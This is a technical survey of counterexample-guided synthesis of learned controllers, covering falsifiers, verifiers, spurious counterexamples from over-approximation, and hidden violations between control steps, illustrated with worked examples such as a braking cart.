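# Counterexample-guided controller synthesis and why spurious counterexamples mislead learning algorithms

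## How a controller is trained, checked and retrained

Counterexample-guided controller synthesis is a family of methods for building a controller together with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. A controller, or policy, is a function that reads the state of a physical system (the position and speed of a car, say) and chooses an action (how hard to brake). A learning algorithm proposes a controller, and a checking tool tests it against the requirement. When the check fails, the tool returns a counterexample, which is a state, a trajectory or a set of states offered as evidence of the failure. The learning algorithm then uses the counterexample to look for a better controller. Many such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, which improves them by trial and error in simulation. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues,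 2026) points out that optimising a reward in this way carries no formal guarantee about the result, so any guarantee has to come from the check.

Tools that reason about all possible runs of a continuous system have to approximate, and the approximation can include dangerous states that the system never enters. A counterexample based on such a state is spurious. It is not obvious how a learning algorithm should respond to one, since the controller may have nothing wrong with it.

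### The closed loop and its rollouts

Engineers usually model the physical system with a differential equation, x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state, u is the action and x′ is the rate at which the state changes. The state changes continuously, but a digital controller π reads it only once every δ seconds. At each reading, the controller computes an action u = π(x), which stays constant until the next reading. Control engineers call this zero-order hold, and each interval of δ seconds is a control step. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) uses a δ of 0.05 seconds in its running example, so a six-second run contains 120 decisions.

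The controller and the physical system, acting on each other over time, form the closed loop. Once π is fixed, the state at each reading determines the action, and the state and action together determine the state at the next reading. The loop is therefore a single map, x⁺ = g(x), from the state at one reading to the state at the next.

Reinforcement learning works from rollouts. A rollout is one simulated run, written down as a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T of states and actions at the control steps. The simulator has to follow the differential equation through each interval to get from s₀ to s₁, but the rollout keeps only the endpoints. A reward function R, which the designer writes, assigns a number to each recorded state and action, and the algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the expected total

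J(π) = E[ Σ βᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ],

where the discount factor β, greater than 0 and at most 1, gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. To train for safety, Wang and Zhu shape R so that it rewards actions leading to goal states and penalises actions leading to unsafe ones.

The algorithm learns about danger only through these numbers, which have two limits. First, J is an average over starting states, so a controller that fails badly from a small part of the starting region may have only a slightly lower J. Second, the safety penalty applies only to recorded states. If no recorded state in any rollout is unsafe, there is no penalty, even if the system was unsafe between recordings.

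### Safety and reach-avoid properties

A safety property specifies a set of unsafe states and requires that no run from any permitted starting state enters it. A reach-avoid property also requires every run to reach a goal set by a deadline. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues, 2025) defines this property for a horizon of H steps. For every starting state x₀, there must be some step k′ ≤ H at which x_k′ is in the goal set, and x_k must be safe at every step k up to and including k′.

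Wang and Zhu require every recorded state to be safe and the last state, s_T, to lie in the goal. A controller that reaches the goal partway through and then leaves it fails this requirement but satisfies the definition of Coppola and colleagues.

Each run either satisfies or violates a property of this kind, but for learning it also helps to know by how much. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, use a function c(s) that is zero or positive exactly when the state s is safe, and they score a run by the smallest value of c along it. A run that reaches an unsafe state gets a negative score, and a worse violation gets a lower one. These scores make it possible to compare two controllers that both fail.

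### Falsifiers and verifiers

Checking a controller is hard because it must be safe from every starting state, and even a small starting region contains infinitely many. A falsifier searches simulations for a violation. Any violation it finds proves the controller unsafe, and the simulated run shows how it fails. A search that finds no violation doesn't prove the controller safe, since an unsafe starting state may lie between the ones tried.

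A verifier tries to prove the property for all starting states at once. Ideally, it would compute the reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can visit from those starting states. If this set contains no unsafe states, the controller is safe. But Kresse and colleagues note that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm can compute the set exactly in every case. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains the whole reachable set and usually other states too.

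Kresse and colleagues build theirs out of boxes, using two operations. Given a box of states and an action, the first encloses every state the system can be in one control step later. The second encloses every state the system passes through on the way, and they call the result a tube. Repeating both operations step by step covers everything the closed loop can do. The controller is certified safe for H steps if none of the tubes over those steps touches the unsafe set. If the boxes at one step fit entirely inside the boxes of the step before, the loop can never leave them, and the certificate holds for unlimited time.

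If the larger set misses the unsafe region, so does the true reachable set inside it, but if the larger set touches that region, the true set may or may not. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that can return "verified", "falsified" or, when it can't establish either, "unknown". It computes guaranteed bounds on an expression over a box of states. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the box into smaller ones, where the approximation is tighter, and tries again.

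The literature uses "sound" in two nearly opposite ways. For Kresse and colleagues, an over-approximation is sound if it omits no trajectory that the real system could take. A verifier built on such an over-approximation never certifies an unsafe system, but it may repeatedly return spurious counterexamples. Boetius and Leue call a search for counterexamples sound if it produces only genuine ones. A falsifier that runs simulations is sound in their sense, but it can still miss the violation in an unsafe controller. They call a search complete if it terminates with a counterexample for every unsafe policy, and they use "verifier" only for a search that is both sound and complete. Soundness in reachability analysis is therefore closer to what Boetius and Leue call completeness. In the following sections, a sound verifier is one that never certifies an unsafe system.

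### The CEGIS loop

The practice of feeding counterexamples back into the search comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications. In 2006 Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, let a programmer write a partial program, a "sketch", with holes in the places that are hard to get right. Their synthesizer filled the holes so that the finished program matched a separate specification. It did so with two cooperating solvers for logical formulas, one proposing values for the holes and the other looking for an input on which the proposal fails. The method is now known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, sets it out in steps that amount to this:

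1. Begin with a small set of test inputs, at first a single random one.
2. Find a candidate program that is correct on every input in the set.
3. Search the whole input space for an input on which the candidate fails.
4. If there is none, stop and deliver the candidate. Otherwise add the failing input to the set and return to step 2.

His smallest sketch is the line y = x · ??, where y must equal x + x. Suppose the first test input is x = 0. Any constant works for that input, so the synthesizer might propose 7. The validator then finds that x = 3 gives 21 instead of the required 6. Once 3 is added to the test set, only the constant 2 works, and it passes the full check.

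The loop depends on Solar-Lezama's empirical hypothesis that, for most sketches, a few well-chosen inputs are enough to determine the solution. Sketches can be constructed for which this is false, and the loop may then have to work through every input. In practice, the hypothesis has held up well. For one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the synthesizer derived more than 1,024 integer constants after examining only 600 candidates. Because synthesis and validation are separate, the loop can also use an incomplete validator such as automated test generation, but passing the check is then weaker evidence that the program is correct.

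Control engineers adopted the scheme, replacing the synthesizer with a learner and the validator with a verifier. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces its spread from programs to digital controllers and to certificates, which are functions over states whose conditions imply stability or safety. In a typical recent case, *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), states that violate the conditions are added to the training sets, and training resumes from the previous parameters. This repeats until the verifier accepts or a time limit is reached. Coppola and colleagues use reinforcement learning as the learner and apply the loop to design battery charging protocols.

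Much of what makes the loop work for programs is lost when the controller is a neural network. A program synthesizer must satisfy every stored input exactly, so each new counterexample rules out at least the current candidate. Gradient training lowers a loss without enforcing these constraints, so it can leave a counterexample uncorrected or bring back an old one. Boetius and Leue therefore state that their repair loop, when used with a verifier in their strict sense, yields a safe policy if it terminates, but that termination cannot be guaranteed in general.

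A controller's counterexample also doesn't show which action would have been correct. In ordinary supervised learning, the correct answer can be available, as in a 2023 system from Wei, Jia and colleagues, described in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*. One of their networks predicts where a key sits in a sorted database, and the specification bounds the permitted error. When the verifier finds a key with too large an error, the specification supplies a correct label, and the pair is added to the training data. Training on these labelled counterexamples produced a verified network in 4 hours, while a run that instead added a penalty to the loss, computed from the verifier's bounds, had not finished after 24. The comparison covers one network on one synthetic database of 145,000 keys, and they note that good counterexamples are easy to find when inputs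 have so few dimensions. Concrete examples worked better than a graded measure in this case, but they were genuine counterexamples with correct labels.

A failing run of a closed loop has no such label. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that nears an obstacle already travelling too fast to stop. Its current state is safe, but every available action leads to a crash. The decision that needs changing came some steps earlier, and the crash doesn't reveal which one it was. Reinforcement learning can search for that decision by rerunning the simulation from the same starting state, collecting the penalty, and trying other actions along the way. This works only if the simulation reproduces the failure.

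### A failure that no run reproduces

For example, suppose a system with one state variable and no motion between readings follows x⁺ = x + u, with the controller u = −0.5x. The state x can start anywhere in [0, 1], and every state below −0.2 is unsafe. The closed loop halves x at each step, so the true reachable states are [0, 0.5] after one step and [0, 0.25] after two, and no run goes below zero.

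A crude verifier could use interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with its range and combines the ranges. With x in [0, 1], the action −0.5x lies in [−0.5, 0]. Adding the two ranges gives [−0.5, 1] for the next state. Repeating the calculation from that range gives [−0.5, 0.25] for the action and [−1, 1.25] for the state after two steps.

| | True reachable states | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
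| Start | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| After one step | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| After two steps | [0, 0.25] | [−1, 1.25] |

Both bounds are correct because they contain every state the system can reach. Both also extend below −0.2, so the verifier reports a failure at the first step. The failing value, −0.5, comes from adding x = 0 to u = −0.5. But the controller outputs −0.5 only when x = 1, and at x = 0 it outputs zero. The verifier treats x and u as independent, so it pairs a state with an action that the controller never takes there.

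The error also compounds. Each step multiplies the width of the interval by 1.5 and halves the width of the true set, so the ratio between them triples. After ten steps, the bound is about 59,000 times as wide as the true set. Real verifiers are far more precise, but they also add a little slack at each step, for instance by enclosing a tilted or curved set in a simple shape, and then start the next step from the enlarged shape. Wang and Zhu use the usual term for this build-up, the wrapping effect.

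Suppose a reinforcement learner receives the reported failure as a training trajectory. A rollout from x = 0 stays at 0, and a rollout from x = 1 goes to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. Neither incurs a penalty, and neither does a rollout from any other starting state, so the learner has no bad action to discourage.

A more precise calculation removes the failure without changing the controller. Substituting u = −0.5x before computing the range gives x⁺ = 0.5x and the exact answer [0, 0.5]. The linear bounds that Li and colleagues describe track this kind of dependence. They are exact for linear functions like this one, but become loose again when f or the controller is nonlinear. Another option is to keep the cruder arithmetic and split the starting interval. With three equal pieces, no bound after one step falls below −0.17. Covering two steps takes five pieces, which suggests how quickly the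 computation can grow with the horizon. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) refines the approximation in this way when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. Trainify, a system described later, builds CEGAR into training.

A coarse approximation can also wrongly show a system failing to reach its target. Coppola and colleagues illustrate this with the same loop, in which x halves on [0, 1]. They label each state only as above 1/4 or not, and build a finite model from the pairs of consecutive labels that occur in real runs. Since "above, above" occurs (1 is followed by 0.5), the model allows it to repeat, and so contains a run that stays above 1/4 at all four readings. Real runs stay above 1/4 for at most two readings. Using triples of labels instead of pairs removes the false run and makes the model match the real runs exactly.

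A learner can also use the size of the interval failure to adjust the controller. Let the controller be u = −kx with an adjustable gain k between 0 and 1. After one step the interval bound is [−k, 1], which overshoots the safety limit of −0.2 by k − 0.2 whenever k exceeds 0.2. At k = 0.5 the overshoot is 0.3. A learner that receives this number and can test how it varies with k can tell that it should lower the gain. At k = 0.2 the overshoot is zero and the verifier certifies one step. The gain has to fall to 0.1 before the verifier certifies two steps.

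The spurious failure helped the learner once it came as a measure of how far the proof fell short. The learner then found a controller that this particular verifier can prove safe. The original controller was just as safe and brought the state towards zero faster. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much performance is lost to get the proof, and on a real system, finding that out takes an experiment.

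### Three causes of a failed check

Wang and Zhu propose that verification of a learned controller can fail for three reasons:

- the controller really does reach an unsafe state (a true counterexample);
- the verifier's approximation contains unsafe states that the system never enters;
- the system passes through an unsafe state in between two control steps.

They present the list as a hypothesis ("We hypothesize"), and their experiments do not count how many failures belong to each cause. They conclude from it that a reinforcement learning algorithm can observe neither approximation errors nor between-step states during training. This claim is better supported, because it follows almost directly from what a rollout records. An approximation error corresponds to no state of the system, and a rollout does not record states in the middle of a control step. Their remedy is to train on the verifier's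 over-approximation itself, which a later section discusses using the Van der Pol oscillator.

A verifier has to enclose the system's motion between readings as well as its states at the readings, and the enclosure of the motion also includes states the system never reaches. A failure reported in the middle of a control step may therefore be real or spurious, and its timing cannot be used to tell which.

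A real excursion between readings is as serious for the physical system as any other violation. A vehicle that enters a forbidden region and leaves before the controller's next reading has still been there. But Wang and Zhu define correctness over the states s₀, …, s_T, and they note that this definition ignores everything that happens within a control step. Boetius and Leue's definition of safe trajectories ignores it too, since their model has no time between steps. Under such specifications, the excursion does not count as a violation. Wang and Zhu's verifier nevertheless checks the full continuous motion to ensure soundness, so it can reject a controller whose every rollout satisfies the specification as written.

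Unlike an approximation error, such an excursion can be found by simulation. The simulator already computes the motion between readings, so a designer could record more of it and penalise any excursions found. Denser recording would still leave gaps, though shorter ones, and the penalty would help only if the specification also covered the additional recorded moments.

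## Vehicle path tracking: retraining on violations found by simulation

The loop is simplest when the checking tool is a falsifier, because every failure it reports is a run that the simulated system actually produced. *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) presents an early loop of this kind for neural networks that steer a car or a quadrotor along a given path. It also gives a method for labelling each state of a failing run with a suggested correct action.

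### Demonstrations from a slower controller

The path is a curve through a list of waypoints. The vehicle may start anywhere in an initial region, and it must stay within a fixed distance of the curve until it reaches a target region. At each control step, a small network maps the vehicle's state to a control input.

Clavière and colleagues trained the network by imitation, because with reinforcement learning a designer would have to turn this requirement into numerical rewards. They argue that a large reward for satisfying the whole property and a large penalty for violating it often work very badly. The demonstrations came from a model-predictive controller (MPC), which uses a model of the vehicle to plan several steps ahead. At each step it searches for the inputs that bring the predicted position closest to a waypoint further along the path, with a penalty for control effort. The vehicle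 carries out the first input, and the MPC then plans again from the new state. Solving this optimisation at every step takes a lot of computation, whereas a small network computes its output almost at once.

The training procedure has four steps:

1. Query the MPC at an initial set of states and record each state with the MPC's input (200 pairs for the car, 100 for the quadrotor).
2. Train the network to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and the recorded inputs.
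3. Run the falsifier on the network in closed loop with the simulated vehicle.
4. If the falsifier finds nothing within its budget, stop. Otherwise, query the MPC at states on the failing runs, add pairs on which the MPC and the network clearly disagree (100 for the car, 50 for the quadrotor), and return to step 2.

Retraining uses both the old and new pairs, because training on the latest failures alone could make the network overfit to them and lose behaviour that was already correct.

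A crash doesn't show which earlier decision caused it, but there is no need to find out, because the MPC supplies an input for every state on the failing run, including states well before the failure. These inputs come with no guarantee, because the MPC's cost function doesn't include the initial region, the target region or the permitted distance from the path. Clavière and colleagues used trial and error to find a cost function that tracked the paths well enough in practice.

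### Searching for a failing run

A vehicle can fail by straying too far from the path or by never reaching the target. The second kind of failure can't be detected from a single state, so Clavière and colleagues replaced the requirement to reach the target with a condition on velocity: the vehicle must never move away from its next waypoint. The falsifier then only has to search for a run that enters a forbidden state.

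It begins at a random starting state x₀ and simulates the run. If the run is safe, the falsifier picks out the state x_j that came closest to a violation and calculates how x_j would change if x₀ moved slightly. The matrix K_j of these derivatives follows from the chain rule, one control step at a time:

K_{j+1} = ( I + δ ( ∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂u/∂x ) ) K_j, with K₀ = I.

Here I is the identity matrix, δ is the length of a control step, f is the vehicle model, and ∂u/∂x is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input. The falsifier shifts x₀ a small distance in the direction that pushes x_j towards the boundary, then simulates again. After a violation, or after a set number of shifts, it restarts from a new random state.

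Clavière and colleagues compared this gradient search with random sampling on networks taken from the middle of training, with 250 runs per method on each network. Random sampling found no counterexamples for any of the ten quadrotor networks, while the gradient search found between 7 and 47 for each. Random sampling also found none for 8 of the 13 car networks, and the gradient search found at least 8 for each of those 8 networks.

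### Results for the two vehicles

For each vehicle, the experiment used five pairs of initial and target regions and five random paths for each pair, giving 25 training runs. Clavière and colleagues chose the network shapes at random and stopped any run that reached 25 rounds.

| | Car | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 12 |
| Hidden layers | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Neurons per layer | 3 to 10 | 10 to 20 |
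| Runs that ended with an empty search | 20 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Rounds in those runs | 1 to 21 | 1 to 5 |

Forty of the 44 successful runs took five rounds or fewer. Clavière and colleagues did not investigate the six failures, but their detailed results suggest possible causes. All five failed car networks had only three or four neurons in the first layer, and all 16 car networks with a wider first layer succeeded, so some networks may have been too small. The failed quadrotor run had the most sharply curved path, with a maximum curvature about twice the next highest.

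It is harder to tell how much the counterexamples contributed, because the study has no comparison run in which the network receives the same number of extra MPC samples from ordinary states. Six of the successful runs also finished in a single round, so counterexamples could have helped little or not at all in those runs.

### Genuine counterexamples and empty searches

The falsifier uses the gradient only to choose where to start the next simulation. It reports a counterexample only when a simulated run violates the property, so a bad gradient wastes time but can't create a spurious failure. The counterexamples are therefore genuine for the simulated model and the property being checked, but they might not occur on a physical vehicle if the model is inaccurate. The velocity condition is also stricter than the original task, so a vehicle that briefly turns away from a waypoint and still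 arrives counts as a failure.

A search that finds no violations is much weaker evidence. If a controller fails from one in every thousand starting states, the chance that 250 independent random starts all miss the failing ones is 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 78%. A gradient search usually does better, but it can get stuck where no small shift brings the run closer to a violation. For one of the 13 car networks, it found no counterexamples in 250 runs, although random sampling found two and a grid of starting states found one. If training had stopped after that gradient search, a faulty network would have counted as a success.

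All 44 successes are based on a search of this kind finding no violations, and Clavière and colleagues leave formal proof to future work. Their falsifier also checks states only at the control steps, so it misses violations that occur between steps, which the next section covers.

### Later uses of falsifiers

Later work used falsifiers to correct other parts of the system. In *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (Ghosh, Pant and colleagues, 2021), the fault lies in the vehicle's perception. The lane-keeping car steers by a weighted sum of its heading error and a camera-based estimate of its distance from the lane centre. The first controller was safe if the estimate was accurate, but the falsifier found runs in which errors in the estimate led to violations. Ghosh and colleagues used these runs to build a simple model of the camera's errors, then synthesised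 a new controller that tolerates them. After 11 counterexample runs, the new controller gave much more weight to heading than to the unreliable distance estimate, and the falsifier found no further violations. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee safety.

Other researchers put the falsifier inside reinforcement learning, where no expert supplies the correct action. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) trains a ship to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions. The falsifier controls a second ship and searches for manoeuvres that obey the rules but make the first ship break one. Each training iteration adds 16 of these scenarios to a pool, and the learner practises on scenarios drawn from it at random.

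Müller and colleagues compared three versions of the falsifier with ordinary training on random encounters, using ten random seeds for each. They then tested the controllers on 10,000 new random encounters.

| | Ordinary training | Training with a falsifier |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules when one applied | 78% | 89–90% |
| Reached the goal | 75% | 44–47% |

On a separate set of scenarios produced by the falsifiers, rule-following rose from 36% to at least 72%. The ships trained this way make larger evasive manoeuvres, and Müller and colleagues see the drop in goal-reaching as a trade-off between following the rules and making progress. Part of the drop may come from the training settings, which they tuned for ordinary training and reused with the falsifier. The method gives no guarantee, so they suggest adding a separate safeguard that overrides the learned controller when necessary.

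### Why a failing run is hard to correct

Removing a counterexample from a classifier is fairly direct. The input is fixed, the specification defines which outputs are acceptable, and one pass through the network shows how far the output is from acceptable. The training algorithm uses the derivative of that error to determine how to change the network's parameters.

In reinforcement learning, whether an action is safe depends on the rest of the run. Whether a car can safely accelerate towards a junction, for example, depends on when it later brakes. Boetius and Leue identify two resulting difficulties. First, checking whether a change to the controller has removed a counterexample requires a new simulation, which takes a lot of computation. Second, differentiating the outcome requires differentiating through the controller at every control step, so the derivative can become very large. If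 each step magnifies a small change by 10%, then 120 steps magnify it about 93,000 times. Clavière and colleagues' falsifier uses a similar product of derivatives, but only to choose starting states, and they rely on the MPC for corrections.

Boetius and Leue's proposal is to train a second network, a safety critic, to predict the outcome. The true safety value V(s) of a state s is the safety score of the run that starts there (the smallest c along it, negative for an unsafe run). The critic Ṽ approximates V without simulating the run. With S_c as the set of stored counterexamples, each of them a starting state, the controller update is

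maximise J(π) subject to Ṽ(s₀) ≥ 0 for every s₀ in S_c,

where J(π) is the expected return. The update is only useful if the critic recognises the failures, so Boetius and Leue repair the critic first:

minimise L(Ṽ) subject to Ṽ(s₀) < 0 for every s₀ in S_c from which the current controller still fails.

L is the critic's ordinary training loss. The two updates alternate until no stored counterexample fails in simulation. The critic takes only a state as input, and Boetius and Leue don't explain how its value changes with the controller's parameters, which a gradient method has to calculate. A critic that also takes the action as input could make this possible.

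They also describe how the alternation can go on forever. For example, suppose a car starts in front of an obstacle. It crashes into a wall if it swerves left and into a parked truck if it swerves right. Stopping is safe but earns less reward. The critic can distinguish these manoeuvres, but each repair uses only the current controller's failure.

| Round | Current controller | Critic after repair | Updated controller |
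|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swerves left and crashes | Rates left unsafe | Swerves right |
| 2 | Swerves right and crashes | Rates right unsafe, left safe again | Swerves left |
| 3 | Swerves left and crashes | Rates left unsafe, right safe again | Swerves right |

The loop has stored the starting state throughout, but that doesn't help, because the critic needs examples of the unsafe trajectories that began there. To address this, Boetius and Leue keep the earlier unsafe trajectories in the critic's training data. In the example, the critic would then rate both swerves unsafe by the second round, and the controller would have to stop.

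Forgetting can affect more than critics. Müller and colleagues' pool holds 1,024 scenarios and discards the oldest first, so each one disappears after 64 iterations. The ship's controller can then relearn that mistake unless the falsifier happens to find it again. Clavière and colleagues, by contrast, keep all their data.

Boetius and Leue's paper contains no experiments and lists an experimental evaluation as future work, so it is unknown whether the critic would be accurate enough for the method to work.

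### When the loop must end

Even if each update fixes every stored counterexample, the loop may never finish. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses this problem for models that map a single input to an output, not for closed-loop systems. It assumes that each update finds parameters that minimise a loss among those that satisfy the specification on every stored counterexample. The verifier then looks for a new violation. If the loop ends, its result also minimises the loss among all parameters that meet the full specification. Whether it ends depends on the model, the permitted inputs and the kind of counterexample the verifier returns.

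| Model | Permitted inputs | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded region with flat sides | Worst violation | Yes |
| Single neuron | Box | Worst violation | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded region | Worst violation | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded region | Worst violation | No |
| Linear model | Bounded region | Any violation | No |

The two positive results assume linear specifications and use the same argument. For these models, the verifier can always find the worst violation at one of the finitely many corners of the input region. When the verifier returns a corner for the second time, the model already satisfies the specification there. Since no other input is worse, the model satisfies it everywhere. This argument fails for a larger network because the worst input can lie anywhere in the region and can move after each update.

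To show what can go wrong with unbounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues construct a small problem with one parameter θ. Writing [z]⁺ for the larger of z and 0, the specification is

[θ − x]⁺ + [−θ]⁺ ≥ 1 for every real number x,

and the loss to minimise is [−θ]⁺. Suppose the learner starts at θ = 1, where the loss is zero. The verifier can return x = 1, where the left side is 0. The learner can fix this without any loss by moving to θ = 2. The verifier then returns x = 2, the learner moves to 3, and so on without end. A solution exists at θ = −1, and every round takes the learner further from it. If x could not exceed 10, the same sequence would stop at θ = 11.

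The last row of the table matters most for falsifiers, which return whatever violation they find. Suppose θ must be at least x for every x between 0 and 1, and the learner always picks the smallest θ that satisfies the stored counterexamples. A verifier that returns the worst violation gives x = 1 immediately, so one correction is enough. But a verifier could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. Each is a genuine counterexample to the current θ, so θ keeps increasing, but it never reaches 1/2, let alone the required 1.

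In a talk on the paper, Boetius and colleagues report that they observed no case of non-termination in practice. They repaired several kinds of static network, including image classifiers and networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Repair with a verifier that stopped at the first violation often needed more rounds than repair with one that found the worst violation, but for the larger networks it usually finished sooner because each round was quicker. On the image classifier, a falsifier was about ten times faster than the first-violation verifier and could find larger violations, so it helped to use the falsifier until it found no more violations and then switch to the verifier.

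The positive results do not carry over to neural controllers in a closed loop. Clavière and colleagues therefore needed a cap, which they set at 25 rounds, and the six runs that reached it might have succeeded with more rounds or might never have succeeded. Kresse and colleagues cite the 2023 analysis as a reason to avoid fine-tuning. A later section describes their repair procedure, which always terminates.

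### Whether real failures make for less cautious controllers

Boetius and Leue expect counterexample-guided repair to produce less conservative controllers than training methods based on over-approximation. This is plausible because training only on real failures does not penalise behaviour that is already safe. When the training signal includes a verifier's approximation error, reducing that error may worsen the controller's performance, as in the one-variable example of the previous section.

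Clavière and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues, and Müller and colleagues all train on concrete counterexamples, but none tests that expectation by comparing the result with a controller trained on an over-approximation. Müller and colleagues' results show that training on real counterexamples can also come with a large loss of performance, since the share of runs in which their ships reached the goal fell by more than 25 percentage points.

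The advantage may also shrink when a proof is required. Verifiers for continuous systems generally over-approximate, so a controller trained only on real failures may be safe and still fail the final check. The designer must then use a more precise verifier or change the controller so that it passes the available one. Changing the controller brings back some of the caution that training on real failures was meant to avoid.

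## A braking cart: violations between two control steps

A run can satisfy the constraint at every control step and still violate it between steps. Wang and Zhu give this as one of three possible causes of a failed verification. A cart that brakes for a single step shows how this happens.

The cart moves along a line and must stay at position p ≤ 1. At one reading it is at p = 0.98 and moving towards the limit at 0.6 units per second. The controller chooses an acceleration of −6 and holds it for the whole control step of δ = 0.2 seconds. After t seconds the position is

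p(t) = 0.98 + 0.6t − 3t².

The cart stops after 0.1 seconds, at p = 1.01. The same acceleration then pushes it backwards, and at the next reading it is at p = 0.98 again, with velocity −0.6. It spends about 58% of the step beyond the limit, from 0.042 to 0.158 seconds.

### What the learner receives

The rollout contains the two readings and the action between them. Both recorded positions are 0.98, so the safety penalty is zero.

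Suppose a verifier that checks the motion within the step rejects this controller and returns the starting state as a true counterexample. Every time the learner reruns the simulation from that state, it gets the same two readings and the same zero penalty. A learner that works only from recorded states can learn no more from this real failure than from a spurious one. Boetius and Leue's repair loop, which uses simulation to check whether a counterexample still fails, would treat this one as already repaired, and the verifier would return it again in the next round.

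The cart fails on every run from this starting state, but no number of rollouts will record the failure. By contrast, if one run in a thousand failed at a recorded state, 1,000 random rollouts would have a 63% chance of including a failure, and 5,000 would have a 99% chance.

Trying other actions helps only partly. Suppose the cart can brake at any rate up to 10, and the learner tries several rates from the same starting state:

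| Braking rate | Position at next reading | Highest position during the step | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.025 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.016 | No |
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.010 | No |
| 9 | 0.92 | 1.000 | No |

The learner can discover that braking rates below 5 are unsafe, but the true threshold is 9, because the cart needs a distance of 0.6²/(2 × braking rate) to stop and has only 0.02. If the reward also discourages hard braking, training will tend to move the controller from 6 towards 5, which makes the unrecorded violation worse.

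### How far a signal can rise within a step

The system's maximum speed or acceleration limits the size of a hidden violation. Let y(t) be a quantity that must stay below some value, such as the cart's position, and let M be the larger of its two recorded values, y(0) and y(δ).

Suppose y never changes faster than L per second. At time t it has had t seconds to rise from its starting value, and it has δ − t seconds left to reach its final value. So

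y(t) ≤ y(0) + Lt and y(t) ≤ y(δ) + L(δ − t).

Both right-hand sides are at most M plus L times the time to the corresponding end. The nearer end is never more than δ/2 away, which gives the speed bound:

y(t) ≤ M + Lδ/2.

Now suppose instead that y has a continuous rate of change and an acceleration of at most A in size. If y rises above both endpoints, it has a highest point somewhere inside the step, and its rate of change there is zero. Moving away from that point by a time s, in either direction, y can fall by at most As²/2. The nearer end is at most δ/2 away, so the peak is at most A(δ/2)²/2 above the value at that end. This gives the acceleration bound:

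y(t) ≤ M + Aδ²/8.

For the cart, A = 6 and δ = 0.2, so the bound is 6 × 0.04/8 = 0.03. The cart rises by exactly this much, from 0.98 to 1.01. Its speed during the step never exceeds 0.6, so the speed bound is 0.06, twice the actual rise. Halving δ halves the speed bound but quarters the acceleration bound, so the ratio between them doubles.

The acceleration bound doesn't apply to every constraint. Suppose a vehicle drives at a constant 0.6 units per second through a forbidden strip 0.12 units wide. If it is on one edge at a reading, it is on the other edge 0.2 seconds later. Its depth inside the strip, measured to the nearer edge, rises steadily to 0.06, then falls steadily to zero. The vehicle doesn't accelerate, but its depth switches abruptly from rising to falling, so the acceleration bound fails. The speed bound holds, and the vehicle reaches it exactly.

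### Four remedies and their costs

**Recording substeps** adds readings within each step without changing the controller. One extra reading at the middle of the step records p = 1.01, so the learner gets a penalty and can find that braking harder reduces it. With m equally spaced intervals per step, the acceleration bound on the violation still hidden between readings falls to Aδ²/(8m²). For braking up to 6, that is 0.0075 with two intervals and 0.0003 with ten. The extra readings take little computation in simulation, but the bound never reaches zero.

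**Shortening the control step** also lets the controller react sooner. With δ = 0.05, a cart braking at 6 can rise at most 0.0019 above its recorded positions. But the controller now makes four times as many decisions per second, so a verifier has four times as many steps to enclose, each of which can add approximation error. Shorter steps can also harm learning. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Ouyang and Zhang, 2025) cites studies in which algorithms designed for discrete time became unstable at high control frequencies. But the paper also proves that shorter steps have an advantage for policies that choose actions at random. Sampling an action and holding it for a step biases the estimated reward, relative to an idealised continuous-time policy, by an amount of the order of the step length.

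**Tightening the constraint** needs no additional data. If the cart brakes at 6 or less, requiring p ≤ 0.97 at every reading guarantees p ≤ 1 throughout. The learner now gets a penalty for a reading of 0.98, and a verifier that checks only the readings can prove safety in continuous time. However, no reading may fall in the last 0.03 units of track, even when the cart is moving slowly. The margin must also cover the hardest braking available, and a fixed margin can make a solvable problem impossible. If the cart can brake at 10, the margin is 0.05 and the limit at readings becomes 0.95. The original starting state then breaks the tightened rule, although braking at 9 or more would keep the cart safe.

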